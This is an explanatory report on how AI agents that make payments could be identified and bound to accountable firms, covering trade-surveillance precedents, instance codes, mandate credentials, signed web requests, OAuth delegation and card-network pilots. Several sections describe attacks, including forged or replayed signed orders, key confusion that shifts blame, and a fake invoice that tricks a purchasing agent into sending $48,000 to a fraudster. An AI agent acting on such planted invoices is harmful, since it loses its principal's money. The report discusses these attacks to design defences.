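On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613 and run the CAT itself with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would send substantially the same data directly to the SEC or a body it appoints. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), so the existing arrangement is still in force in early December 2026. The proposal would also require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, because the SEC can't put records from different firms in order if the firms' clocks differ.

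According to Randall, the American Securities Association welcomed the proposal, even though it would give control of the database to the government whose surveillance the group had warned about. Direct control would make it clearer who is accountable for the cost, but it would do little to reassure people who mainly worry about what officials might do with the data.

### Evidence that the identifiers help

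The costs of these systems are much better documented than their benefits. No study seems to have compared fraud, manipulation or the length of investigations before and after a regulator introduced identifiers. The evidence of benefits consists of some academic research that depended on identifying codes, a few enforcement cases, and the opinions of people who use the systems.

Codes let researchers answer questions that they can't answer with anonymous data. Terrence Hendershott and Ryan Riordan, in *Algorithmic Trading and the Market for Liquidity* (2013), used data from the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse that marked algorithmic orders in 30 leading shares in January 2008, several years before the law required a flag. Algorithms sent 52% of the volume of market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price. They tended to accept other traders' offers when trading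 was cheap and to post their own when it was expensive. A simple flag can therefore help a regulator understand algorithms in general, but it can't show which one misbehaved.

Account-level data can do more, because they can show how a particular type of trader behaved. On 6 May 2010, in what became known as the flash crash, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (2017), examined trading in one important stock-index futures contract, using records with a code for the account behind every trade. They classified 16 of the 15,422 accounts active that day as high-frequency traders and found that these did not change their trading pattern as prices fell, which nobody could have tested without the codes.

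The same crash also shows the limits of identification. In April 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader based near London, with manipulating that futures contract, including on the day of the crash. He had used customised software to place large orders that he didn't intend to fill, and he later pleaded guilty. The exchange had known who he was all along and had contacted him about his orders in 2010. It took years to recognise his behaviour as a crime and build a case, and a better identifier would not have helped much with either.

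The CAT has had a more direct success. In December 2022 the SEC accused Lawrence Billimek, an employee of a large asset manager, of tipping off an associate about the firm's upcoming trades, in a scheme that allegedly made $47 million. The SEC said its staff had used the CAT to identify the associate's trades. This is good evidence that the CAT can help find a culprit, but a single case chosen by the agency can't show how often it helps, or whether blue sheets would have been enough.

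I find the behaviour of the firms that pay for the system more informative.

When the exchanges asked in 2025 about dropping customer codes altogether to save money, industry groups worried that they would get more blue-sheet requests instead, and that answering these would cost more. The New York Stock Exchange told the SEC that its exchanges needed the codes for their regulatory work. Brokers and exchanges had complained about the CAT's cost for years, so their reluctance to lose the codes suggests that the codes save some effort.

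Identifiers also help only if firms report them correctly. In 2019 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined Goldman Sachs International £34.3 million over failures that affected 220.2 million transaction reports across almost ten years. A small company that deploys AI agents could probably make similar mistakes, since even a large bank with a compliance department did.

### What carries over to AI agents

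The CAT's separation of codes from names should work well for AI agents, and so should its linking of each step to the one before. Its finances suggest being selective about what goes into a central database. Attaching a code to every agent payment could be cheap, but collecting every message that agents exchange would repeat the CAT's problem with volume. It would also be wise to decide who will run and pay for a registry before building it.

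Trading rules rely heavily on licences. Investment firms and brokers are few compared with the potential users of AI agents, and a regulator can inspect them, fine them or put them out of business. Somebody who runs an agent on a home computer has no licence for a regulator to revoke. Identifiers can still cover private users. The CAT assigns codes to ordinary investors, which it can do because they have to trade through a broker that checks who they are. Banks could make the same checks for agents that make payments, but there is no obvious equivalent for an agent that only sends emails or places orders with suppliers.

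The EU's test of uniqueness would also need to change. One identifier for each set of code or trading strategy is reasonable for a program that a firm maintains for months, but it would give the purchasing agent and the payment agent the same identifier if they ran on the same software. Chan and colleagues point out that an agent could also call copies of itself through a programming interface, or train or program another agent. A firm's list of algorithms isn't designed for this. Software would have to issue an identifier to each instance automatically, because compliance officers couldn't issue them fast enough.

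India makes brokers responsible for tagging their customers' algorithms, which looks like the best starting point for agents that individuals use. This works only for orders that arrive through a programming interface the broker controls, so orders from an agent that logs in with its owner's password would go untagged.

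## Choosing what the identifier names and who answers for it

An AI agent is harder to name than a trading firm's algorithm because a code could refer to more things. The $48,000 payment in the invented case involved a trained model, a product built on that model, two running copies and a firm that wanted to buy something. A designer has to choose which of these the code refers to, then connect the code to someone who can answer for the payment.

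### What a code can refer to

*AI Identity* distinguishes the trained model, the configured agent, the process running on a computer and the authority that a principal has delegated. It warns that confusing them leads to solutions that don't fit the problem. For tracing a payment, there are five main options:

| The code refers to | Question it can answer | What it leaves open in the invented case |
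|---|---|---|
| A model | Which trained system made the decision, and who else might have the same fault? | Which of the model's many users was involved |
| A configured agent (a model with its instructions, tools and access rights) | Which product was at work, and what could it do? | Which of the product's copies sent the money |
| A running instance | Which copy sent the money, and what else did it do? | Who answers for that copy |
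| A single task | Which job was the payment part of? | Whether the same copy misbehaved on other jobs |
| A principal | Who answers for the payment? | Which agent sent it, or whether an agent sent it at all |

Choosing to identify an "instance" leaves a further choice about what counts as one. In *IDs for AI Systems*, it means one user's history of interaction with a system. Engineers who run large computer systems usually identify a process instead. Under SPIFFE, a common standard for this, a process gets a short-lived certificate after an automatic check of details such as which software package it runs. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, point out that such a certificate identifies the infrastructure but not the model running on it. The certificate also may not correspond to one customer, since a process can serve several customers and a long conversation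 can move between processes. The bank needs a code for the conversation. The deployer probably needs identifiers for both the conversation and the process, because stopping the agent requires finding the right machine.

*Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper from the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), questions whether payments need a fixed identity for agents in the near term. Vendors retrain models and change their tools, so the agent that a bank approved in March may differ from the one that pays an invoice in June. The paper puts more weight on checking who authorised each action, for how long and within what limits. These checks would be enough to reject a payment above the firm's limit. They would help less if an agent with valid authority malfunctioned at three banks, because without a shared identifier for the agent, the banks couldn't tell that they had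 the same problem.

An instance code looks like the best starting point because the deployer can use it to look up the model, the task and the customer. The name of the model or the customer would be less specific, since many customers can use the same model and one customer can run many agents.

### Assigning codes when agents change

In the system:instance format, the purchasing agent might have the code buyer-3:58102, in which buyer-3 is the system and 58102 is this copy of it. The payment agent might be payer-1:90417. (All the codes here are invented.)

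A deployer can easily generate a code when a user presses a "new chat" button. It is less obvious what to do when someone copies or alters an existing agent. Chan and colleagues suggest rules for four such cases, which would work like this for the small firm:

| What happens | Resulting code | Link to add |
|---|---|---|
| An employee reopens the purchasing agent's saved session | Still buyer-3:58102 | None |
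| An employee regenerates an answer and continues from both versions | buyer-3:58230 and buyer-3:58231 | Both to buyer-3:58102 |
| The deployer's software combines the purchasing agent with an invoice checker | team-1:10006 | To both of the original agents |
| Someone fine-tunes the payment system (trains it further on new examples) | payer-2, followed by a number for each copy | From payer-2 to payer-1 |

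Chan and colleagues offer the first rule tentatively, but if reopening a session produced a new code, a user could clear an agent's record of past incidents by closing the session and opening it again. The two versions in the second case need separate codes because they act independently once they split, so one could send money to a fraudster while the other orders printer paper. A combined agent gets its own code because the original agents can keep working alongside it. Fine-tuning or replacing the underlying model can change how every copy behaves, so either one changes the first part of the code.

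The deployer can apply these rules only to changes it can see. A user could copy an old conversation by hand into a new chat with a clean record. A user could also run a program at home that questions two of the deployer's agents and merges their answers, and the deployer would see two unrelated conversations. The deployer could look for this by comparing everything a customer types in different chats, but Chan and colleagues think such invasive measures may be appropriate only where the stakes are high.

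### Following the links between parent and child

Suppose the bank receives a payment order from payer-1:90417. The record for that code lists buyer-3:58102 as the parent, so the bank can look up the purchasing agent's history and ask the deployer about that agent.

Links from parent to child are useful too. Suppose a fake invoice misled the purchasing agent, which then created six payment agents, and the bank has seen only one of them. If the parent's record lists its children, the deployer can stop the other five before they pay anyone. If the records link only from child to parent, the deployer has to search every payment agent it runs to find those with the same parent.

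Someone has to record the link when the parent creates the child, since the child may finish its work and disappear within a minute. The record also has to outlast both agents, because a dispute over the money could take years. This is manageable if one deployer runs both agents. If the purchasing agent hires a payment agent from a second company, that company has to find out which agent is the parent, and a dishonest parent could give it another agent's identifier. A signed statement from the first deployer would prevent this.

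A similar problem arises when one company builds on another's system. The firm's deployer may rent its purchasing agent from a larger AI company and add its own instructions. Chan and colleagues say the deployer should then pass on the larger company's identifier or include the same information in its own. Otherwise, a flaw in the rented system would look like the deployer's fault.

### How often an agent leaves a trace

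An identifying code helps an investigator only if the agent's actions leave a record of it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) calls the set of actions that leave such a record the "accountability surface". The paper describes China's national identity system for agents, and its authors work for organisations involved in building it, but this part of their analysis applies to any scheme.

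Suppose that the purchasing agent logs in to a supplier's website, makes 40 requests there and exchanges 200 messages with the supplier's sales agent. The designer has four options:

- **No trace.** The supplier has only its ordinary logs.
- **Per session.** The agent proves its identity once, when it connects. The supplier can show that the agent was there, but if an attacker takes over the connection halfway through, the later requests look like the agent's own.
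- **Per call.** Each of the 40 requests carries its own proof, so the supplier can show which agent placed the order.
- **Per message.** The agent also signs each of the 200 messages. If the two sides later disagree about who proposed a new bank account, the signature settles which agent sent that message.

Requiring proof more often also makes it faster to cut off a bad agent. If the supplier checks credentials on every call, a withdrawn credential stops working at the next request, whereas if it checks only at login, the agent can continue until the session ends.

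However, finer records make the agent's actions easier to link. All 40 requests carry the same code, so the supplier can reconstruct what the firm looked at, which prices it compared and how often it came back. If the firm's agent uses the same code with another supplier, the two suppliers can pool their records and follow it across both sites. A court can also demand each supplier's log, or a hacker can steal it.

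A record per call seems about right for payments, since a payment order is a single call and the bank keeps a record of it anyway. Signing every message makes sense when agents negotiate terms that somebody may dispute. A session record, or no record at all, should be enough for browsing a catalogue. The Chinese system follows a similar principle and requires a proof on each call only for services that require accountability. Even the most detailed records leave out actions that an agent takes through services outside the scheme, which investigators would have to trace by conventional means.

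### Binding an agent to an organisation

Once the bank knows which agent acted, it needs to know who answers for it. Thomas Hardjono of MIT, in an analysis reported by GLEIF, counts five parties with separate obligations in a typical agent payment: the consumer, the AI provider, the cloud company that hosts the agent, the payment start-up and the bank. A binding can record who accepted which role, but it can't determine how a court would divide the loss among them. The payment agent's record should therefore name both the deployer that ran the agent and the firm that authorised it.

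For organisations, an obvious starting point is the legal entity identifier (LEI), a 20-character code for a company or other legal body. Financial regulators around the world already use it in their reporting rules. But LEIs are public, so a fraudster can copy one into a message. The verifiable LEI (vLEI) addresses this by adding digitally signed credentials that let a company prove its identity and a member of staff prove their role in it.

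GLEIF's paper, dated September 2026, proposes to extend this chain to software through an Agent Mandate Credential. In the paper's example, a chief financial officer authorises an agent to exchange currencies up to a set limit. For the small firm, it would work as follows:

1. The firm obtains an LEI and a vLEI.
2. Its finance director receives a credential that confirms her role.
3. She issues a mandate to the purchasing agent, which states what it may do, whom it may pay, its limit of $5,000 and the date on which its authority ends.
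4. The agent sends the bank a payment order together with all of these credentials.
5. The bank checks the chain back to the firm, makes sure that nobody has revoked the mandate, and compares the payment with its terms.

The bank would reject the $48,000 payment at the last step. The agent would never need the firm's banking password, because the mandate shows that the agent may request a payment and the bank makes the payment itself.

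A mandate can't contain everything the bank needs to know, because it is fixed when the director signs it, while the amount already spent and the list of sanctioned companies can change between payments. GLEIF therefore separates the mandate from the checks made at the time of payment. It doesn't specify who would run those checks, but lists five candidates, including the customer's bank, the payment network and the customer. According to the paper, it wouldn't be practical for small businesses to run the checks themselves, so the firm in the invented case would probably depend on its bank.

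Sub-agents are a more serious gap. The director gave her mandate to the purchasing agent, but the payment agent sent the money. GLEIF hasn't settled whether an agent should be able to delegate part of its authority or whether each agent needs a separately issued credential, and its proposed pilot for supplier payments leaves out chains of agents. Separate credentials would be safer but slower, since the director would have to approve each payment agent. If agents can delegate, each step has to narrow the authority, a principle that *AI Identity* calls scope attenuation. That report found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain verify this. The sub-agents would also have to share one budget, since ten of them could otherwise spend $5,000 each.

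Checking a chain of credentials also takes computing time. GLEIF estimates that checking a chain of four takes about a millisecond if the checker already has up-to-date copies of the necessary keys, and several seconds if it has to fetch everything. At 28 million payments a day, a rough figure for everyday consumer purchases of this kind in the United States, the checks would require less than one server with stored copies and thousands without them. But a bank that relies on an hour-old copy may accept a mandate that the firm revoked 50 minutes ago.

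GLEIF runs the system it recommends, and some of the paper's co-authors work for companies whose products it uses as examples. The paper is a proposal for discussion, not GLEIF's official position. The proposal has no agreed data format for the mandate and no standard way for banks to receive one. Many small firms don't have an LEI, because the companies that have needed one mostly trade in financial markets. Still, the basic idea is sound. Tying agents to an existing register of companies avoids building a new one, and a deployer could adopt the approach before most of its customers do.

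LEIs are for organisations, so binding an agent to a consumer requires another method. China's system, for instance, binds agents to people through the national identity service.

### Treating the program as the identity

All of these credentials depend on keys, and a key can't show which program used it, so someone who stole a copy of the key could use it with a different program. In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to solve this by making the program itself the identity.

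Their method relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of files that change if anyone alters the file. The agent's identifier combines hashes of its program and configuration with its user's ID and a readable name. The user registers the identifier on a blockchain, a shared public record that is very hard to alter. The agent must then show that it is running the registered program by using zero-knowledge proofs, which let other people verify that a computation ran correctly without seeing the private data that went into it.

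The proofs come in three stages. The agent first compares a scan of the operator's face with a stored template and proves that the two are similar enough. It then proves that its configuration matches the fingerprint on the blockchain. Finally, it proves for each turn that the registered program handled the input and produced the output. Each proof also verifies the one before it, so nobody can remove or reorder a step without breaking the chain.

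Lin and colleagues built a prototype and measured it on a computer with an Apple M1 chip and 16 GB of memory:

| Stage | Time to produce the proof | Time to check it | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's face | 15.0 seconds | 14 milliseconds | 238 KB |
| Configuration | 31.4 seconds | 28 milliseconds | 488 KB |
| First turn of work | 40.1 seconds | 43 milliseconds | 737 KB |
| Second turn | 37.7 seconds | 74 milliseconds | 987 KB |
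| Third turn | 38.3 seconds | 93 milliseconds | 1,236 KB |

The program ran for less than 20 milliseconds at each stage, so almost all of the time went on the proofs. A bank can check them with little computation, but the agent took just under two minutes to produce the proofs for three turns of work, or about two minutes and 40 seconds with the face and configuration proofs. That delay might be tolerable before a $48,000 transfer but not before a $10 purchase. At the same rate, a job with 100 turns would end with a proof of about 25 MB and take more than an hour, though faster hardware would shorten that time.

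Registration costs money too. Ethereum, the blockchain network whose software the prototype used, charges for computation in units called gas. Registering a user took 390,325 units, registering an agent took 507,763, and an update took about 129,000. The price of gas varies a lot. If a unit cost 10 billionths of an ether and an ether cost $3,000, registering an agent would cost about $15 and each update about $4, which would add up for a deployer that updates its software every day.

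The bigger limitation is that the proofs cover the program around the language model but not the model itself, which runs on another company's server. They can show that an answer came from that server, but not which version of the model produced it or whether a fake invoice had misled the model. Two copies with the same program, configuration, user and name would also seem to get the same identifier, so the bank would still need an instance code. The face scan is also awkward for companies, as the paper's own sample identifier belongs to a sales division rather than a person.

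Ramil and colleagues would add a fingerprint of the agent's behaviour, so that a sudden change in its performance could reveal that someone had swapped the model. But *AI Identity* points out that the same model can respond differently to the same input, which makes behaviour an unreliable way to identify an agent. Although an unexplained change is a good reason to investigate, it is weak evidence of who acted.

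### Shared keys

Much simpler mistakes can break a binding. If the firm's purchasing agent, payment agent and invoice checker all use one API key, the bank's records show only that key. The bank can't tell which agent sent the $48,000, and it can't block one of them without blocking all three.

This seems to be common. *AI Identity* reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having identities of their own, and that 45.6% run them on shared API keys. These figures trace to *State of AI Agent Security 2026*, a report by Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents. The Nexus Guard, in *45.6% of AI Agents Share Credentials. Only 21.9% Have Their Own Identity*, credits them to a different company, AGAT Software, but gives more detail. The survey covered more than 900 executives and practitioners, and the 45.6% are technical teams that rely on shared keys when agents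 authenticate to each other, which is narrower than running agents on shared keys in general.

A vendor of agent-management software benefits from alarming numbers, so the exact percentages warrant some caution. A separate survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, had similar results. It found that the most common ways for agents to log in were fixed API keys, usernames with passwords, and shared service accounts, and that only 21% of organisations kept a real-time list of their agents.

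Even a carefully designed scheme can have this problem with sub-agents. In the Chinese system, a sub-agent that uses its parent's connection to the identity service also uses its parent's key. He and colleagues acknowledge that this makes its signatures indistinguishable from the parent's, so a trace can identify only the family of agents. In the invented case, the trace would lead to the right firm but would not establish whether the purchasing agent or the payment agent was at fault.

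The remedy is to give each sub-agent its own key and have the parent agent sign a statement that it created the sub-agent. Software can do this in well under a second. But the Chinese system deliberately requires a person to link each new agent with its own key, so that people knowingly accept responsibility for it, and a person can't do that for 100 sub-agents a minute. A reasonable compromise would be for the person to approve the parent once, along with limits on how many sub-agents it may create and how much they may spend in total.

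### Front persons

A binding can also work as designed and still lead to the wrong person. Suppose the fraudulent supplier uses an agent too, and the agent's registered principal is a student who accepted $200 to scan their face. The trace leads to a real person whom the law can hold responsible, but the student has never heard of the small firm and doesn't have $48,000.

He and colleagues call such people straw principals. Some take money, some act under threat, and others are victims of identity theft who don't know that they have an agent. Systems that require people to register under their real names have repeatedly produced black markets in verified accounts, and He and colleagues expect the same here. Their own system makes straw principals easier to use, because a person who has been verified once can link any number of agents. Shell companies can play the same role. An LEI shows that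 a company exists, but not whether it was set up only to receive stolen money.

Repeating the face check for every agent would make front persons more expensive to use, but also inconvenience everyone who runs agents honestly. It would be less intrusive to repeat the check only when someone links an unusual number of agents, or when an agent first asks to move a large sum. Neither approach would stop a fraudster who needs just one agent and one willing student. Investigators would then have to find out who paid the student and where the $48,000 went, as they already do when criminals move stolen money through other people's bank accounts.

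## Attaching an identifier to a payment and checking it

Anyone can type payer-1:90417 into a message, so a bank that receives a payment order with this code needs to check that it is genuine. Most of the necessary technology already exists. The hard part is combining it so that the bank learns which agent sent the order and whether the agent had permission.

### Attacks on an identifier

Chan and colleagues describe three attacks that a verifiable identifier has to withstand. In one, an attacker alters the identifier on its way to the bank, perhaps swapping in another agent's code to shift the blame. Ordinary web encryption prevents most of this. In another, a fraudster makes up an identifier and attributes it to a reputable deployer. The deployer can prevent this by signing its identifiers, provided someone the bank trusts confirms which public key belongs to the deployer.

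The fraudster could also copy a genuine identifier, including its signature, and attach it to a different agent's payment. This is harder to stop because the identifier is real. To prevent it, each payment needs a new signature that covers the agent's code, the amount and the payee together, so that the signature won't match any other payment.

An attacker who can't change a signed order can still send it again, which is called a replay. If the bank receives the same valid $4,800 order ten times and pays it every time, the firm pays $48,000 instead of $4,800. To prevent this, the agent usually includes in each order an expiry time and a nonce, which is a number it never reuses. The bank then refuses any order that has expired or repeats a nonce.

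The other attack is to steal the private key and sign new orders with it. Deployers can keep the key in hardware that signs messages but never releases the key. This helps, but an attacker who takes over the deployer's server may still be able to use the hardware to sign orders. Deployers can also limit the damage by giving each agent its own key and replacing keys often, though somebody still has to notice the theft and withdraw the stolen key.

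All of these defences assume an honest deployer. Chan and colleagues list trust in whoever issued the identifier as a separate condition, since a dishonest deployer can sign a false statement.

### A signed web request

Agents mostly communicate with banks and shops through HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. Backman, Richer and Sporny (2024) set out the internet standard for signing an HTTP request in *HTTP Message Signatures*. They explain that encryption alone isn't enough because it protects only one connection at a time. If the bank pays a security company to filter its traffic, that company decrypts each request and sends it on over a new connection. A signature inside the request lets the bank check that nobody changed the signed parts along the way. The sender chooses which parts to sign because intermediaries often have legitimate reasons to change others, and those changes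 would invalidate a signature that covered the whole request.

That standard doesn't specify where the bank should find the public key. The Web Bot Auth working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is developing a way to do this. In the group's September 2026 draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026) propose that whoever provides an agent should publish its public keys at a web address and include that address in every request. The bank and the deployer then need no prior arrangement. The draft is a work in progress that expires in March 2027, and its authors work for Cloudflare and Google.

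A simplified signed order for the invented payment might look like this. The draft has no field for an instance code, so this example adds an Agent-ID field.

| Field | Simplified value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Request | POST to bank.example/payments | The type of request and its destination |
| Body | Pay $48,000 to the supplier's account | The payment order itself |
| Content-Digest | 9c41… | A fingerprint (hash) of the payment order |
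| Agent-ID | payer-1:90417 | The instance that sent the order |
| Signature-Agent | deployer.example | Where to find the public key |
| Signature-Input | Signed parts: request type, destination, Content-Digest, Agent-ID, Signature-Agent. Created 10:00, expires 10:02. Key 5d20…, nonce 83310, tag web-bot-auth | What the signature covers, and how to check it |
| Signature | e7b8… | The signature |

To produce this, the deployer's software computes the fingerprint of the payment order. It then writes the signed parts and their values into a text with a fixed format and signs that text with the private key. The bank can check the result in this order:

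1. Read the signature fields, and reject the request if they are missing or garbled.
2. Make sure that the signature hasn't expired and covers everything the bank requires.
3. Get the public key from deployer.example, or use a recent copy.
4. Rebuild the text from the request as it arrived, and check the signature against it.
5. Compute the fingerprint of the payment order and compare it with the signed one.
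6. Make sure that the nonce is new.
7. Decide whether this agent may make this payment.

In the third step, the bank can blame the wrong party if it files keys only by their own code. Suppose a fraudster publishes a key at fraud.example and sends the bank a harmless request, so the bank stores the key. The fraudster then signs a payment order with the same key but gives deployer.example as the address. The bank finds the stored key, sees that the signature matches, and blames the deployer. The deployer can't detect this, because the bank never contacts its site. Meunier and Major therefore require the bank to look up the address and the key as a pair.

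The draft's minimum requirements are also too weak for payments. A signature can meet them while covering little more than the name of the bank's website and the address of the deployer's keys. Anyone who sees such a request can attach its signature to a different order for the same bank until the signature expires, and the recommended maximum is 24 hours. Meunier and Major made the fingerprint of the body optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages, and requiring it would make agents compute it before sending each message. That is sensible for a search engine's crawler, but a bank should insist on the fingerprint, a nonce and an expiry time of minutes. The draft lets the bank refuse an inadequate request and ask for a better signature.

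Another limitation is that the verified identifier doesn't show which agent sent the order. It is a web address, which in this example belongs to the deployer. The deployer can add the instance code in an extra signed field, as the example does, but unless each agent has its own key, the bank has to trust the deployer that the code is correct.

A fraudster can also register a new web address for a few dollars and sign every request correctly. Meunier and Major acknowledge that an agent can switch addresses, and say that the protocol is for honest clients that want websites to recognise them. A bank should probably treat an unfamiliar address as cautiously as a new payee.

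A companion proposal by Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, would let an operator publish a standard description of its agent, including its purpose and how many requests to expect from it. The description could help a bank's fraud team, but its reliability depends on the operator who writes it.

### Proving that the agent had permission

Even if the bank knows that payer-1:90417 sent the order, it doesn't know whether the firm allowed the payment. OAuth is the most common way to give software permission. The firm logs in to its bank and approves the agent's request for access. The bank then issues a token, which the agent presents with each order.

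With many tokens, though, the bank can't tell the agent's actions from the user's. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, calls this impersonation and recommends explicit delegation instead, in which the agent proves that it acts for someone else. Token Exchange, a 2020 extension to OAuth, has a suitable format. The token's "subject" field names the firm and its "actor" field names the agent, so the bank can record both.

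A basic token might show only that the agent may make payments. A 2023 extension, Rich Authorization Requests, allows for details such as the amount and the payee. Tying the token to the agent's key is also wise, because otherwise anyone who steals the token can use it.

South considers the existing OAuth framework good enough when the user is present and one organisation controls both the agent and the services it uses. It works less well when an agent operates across companies or keeps running after the user has left, and purchasing agents often do both.

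### Purchase mandates and the card networks

A shop and a card issuer need to know what the buyer agreed to buy, which an access token doesn't usually record. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, records it in signed statements called mandates. If the buyer is present, the shop signs the contents and price of the basket, then the buyer signs to approve them. Otherwise, the buyer signs conditions in advance, such as "six office chairs for no more than $1,500". The card network and the issuer receive a separate mandate showing that an agent was involved.

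These mandates record the terms of a purchase, whereas GLEIF's proposed mandate credential mainly shows that a company's officer appointed the agent. A bank could reasonably ask for both before it releases a large payment.

The card networks have developed their own schemes. Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 and said it had created the protocol with Worldpay and Cloudflare, according to PYMNTS's *Visa and Ramp Develop AI Agents for Corporate Bill Pay*. The protocol builds on HTTP Message Signatures, so a shop can check an agent's signature much as the bank does in the example. Mastercard followed in March 2026 with Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. This is a signed record of what the buyer asked for, which others can compare with what the agent bought.

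Both networks also use card tokens, which are different from OAuth tokens. A card token replaces the card number, and the network can restrict it to one shop or one agent, so a thief who copies it gains much less than one who copies the card number. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that Mastercard wants shopping agents to use tokens for whichever card the customer has chosen. This lets customers keep their card rewards and keeps the purchases on card networks such as Mastercard's.

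Each method would give the firm's bank different information about the $48,000 payment:

| Method | Who vouches | What the bank learns | Would it stop the payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed request | The deployer | Whose key signed the order | No, because the genuine agent sent it |
| OAuth token that names the firm and the agent | The bank that issued it | Which customer the agent acts for | Only if the token includes a limit |
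| Purchase mandate | The firm | What the firm agreed to buy | Yes, if it excludes this amount or payee and the bank checks |
| Card token for one agent | The card network | Which card and agent the payment came from | Only if the card has a low enough limit |

The methods can be used together, and a bank needs at least two of them to know both who sent an order and whether the firm agreed to it. Visa's *AI agents and security* similarly argues that knowing which software sent a request isn't enough, and that the agent also needs the right permissions and a verified business behind it. The argument is sound, though Visa sells products that do these checks.

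Competing schemes could force a shop to support several kinds of agent check. In September 2026 Visa, Mastercard and Ant International, a payments company based in Singapore, said they had begun work on a shared know-your-agent framework. It would let card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces recognise each other's trusted agents, according to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026). It builds on Visa's protocol, Ant's Agentic Mobile Protocol and Verifiable Intent. Each company would still decide for itself which payments to approve.

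The three companies are working through BuildFin.ai, a platform convened by Singapore's central bank. They say the framework could cut integration costs and bring new services to market sooner. That is plausible but untested, since they have only started to collaborate.

### Why chains of agents are still hard

So far, the firm has given permission directly to the agent that pays. But in the invented case, the firm gave permission to the purchasing agent, which then created the payment agent. The purchasing agent could give its own token to the payment agent, but then the payment agent would have all of the purchasing agent's authority, and the bank would see only the purchasing agent's name.

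Token Exchange is a better option. The purchasing agent asks the server that issued its token for a new one that lists the payment agent as the current actor and the purchasing agent as an earlier one. The bank can record the whole list, but the standard treats earlier actors as information only, so the bank must base its decision on the firm and the current actor. It has to trust that the server checked that the purchasing agent was allowed to delegate and passed on no more authority than it had.

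That works if one company runs the server and both agents. If the payment agent belongs to a second company, that company may not know what the first company's agent was allowed to do, or may have no reason to trust what it is told. *AI Identity* concludes that OAuth handles a single delegation well but not a chain of them. A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, doesn't solve this because it leaves decisions about identity and authority to other protocols. Adding more signatures to the web request doesn't help either. Meunier and Major allow a later signature to cover an earlier one, but this proves only that the earlier one was present.

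Some tokens let an agent narrow its authority without asking a server. Google researchers proposed one design, called macaroons, in 2014. Here is how it could work for the firm:

1. The bank gives the purchasing agent a token that allows payments up to $5,000, with a check code that the bank computes from a secret.
2. The purchasing agent adds a line, "this supplier only, up to $800". It computes a new check code from the old code and the added line, and discards the old code from the copy it passes on.
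3. The payment agent sends the token to the bank with its order.
4. The bank starts from its secret, recomputes the codes line by line and confirms that the last one matches.

The payment agent could add restrictions but couldn't remove any, because it would need the code that the purchasing agent left out. The token's authority can therefore only shrink. But in this basic form only the bank can check the token, and the token doesn't show who added which line. The bank would also still have to track any budget that several sub-agents share.

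The wording of the limits also causes trouble. Software can easily tell that $800 is less than $5,000, but not so easily whether a consultant's invoice counts as "office supplies". If the firm states its wishes in ordinary language, some agent has to interpret them at each step, and a small misreading at each of four steps could add up to a purchase nobody wanted.

South expects users to face thousands of authorisation requests as agents multiply, so the firm can't realistically approve every step itself. For now, it is probably safest for payments to keep chains short and have the bank or deployer issue a new, narrowly scoped token to each agent that can move money.

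### When a tricked agent signs correctly

Suppose the firm signs a mandate that lets the purchasing agent spend up to $50,000 on a packaging machine. A fraudster then emails the agent a convincing invoice with a fake supplier's account details. The purchasing agent accepts the invoice and tells the payment agent to send $48,000. The payment agent has a genuine key, a current token and a mandate that covers the amount, so the bank's checks all succeed and the money goes to the fraudster.

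The signature shows only that somebody used the key, not that the agent did what its principal wanted. Meunier and Major add in their draft that a valid signature doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request.

Mandates narrow the gap but can't close it, because nobody can list every unwanted purchase in advance. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) describes a related problem with company cards, where an agent can stay within a card's limit and still exceed its authority to buy. For example, an agent with permission to buy laptops might spend the same amount on a gaming console.

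Other checks would be more likely to catch the fake supplier. The mandate could name the supplier and its account. The bank could compare the payee's name with the name on the receiving account, and the firm could have a person phone the supplier before the first payment. Businesses already use such checks against email invoice fraud, and the checks are just as useful when the fraud targets an agent.

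After the fraud, the signatures still show that the order came through the deployer's system and that the bank received it unaltered, which rules out several explanations. They also help the bank show that it followed the agreed procedure, which might leave the firm with the loss. A scheme with more signatures therefore may not protect a small firm better.

### What companies are using

By late 2026, companies had tested several parts of these schemes with real payments, mostly in small pilots. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes two of these tests.

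Visa runs the first with BILL, which helps businesses pay invoices, and Billtrust, which helps suppliers collect payment. When an agent starts a payment, Billtrust uses Visa's protocol to authenticate it, and BILL completes the payment. Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026) reported in October that the agents use card tokens and can finish a payment without a person logging in. Radar Digital's *Visa, BILL and Billtrust test payments with AI agents* (2026) notes that the buyer still decides which invoices to approve. If a person at the small firm approved the fake invoice, the agent would pay it.

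The other pilot gives the agent more freedom. Hyundai Card, a South Korean credit card company, tested an agent that manages euros in an account with Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit. The agent can ask to exchange currencies when the account needs money. Kinexys first verifies the agent's identity and authority, then compares the request with a mandate that Hyundai Card signed. A Kinexys agent then carries out the trade, refers it to a person or refuses it. Referral seems a useful addition because it gives the bank an alternative to refusing every unusual payment.

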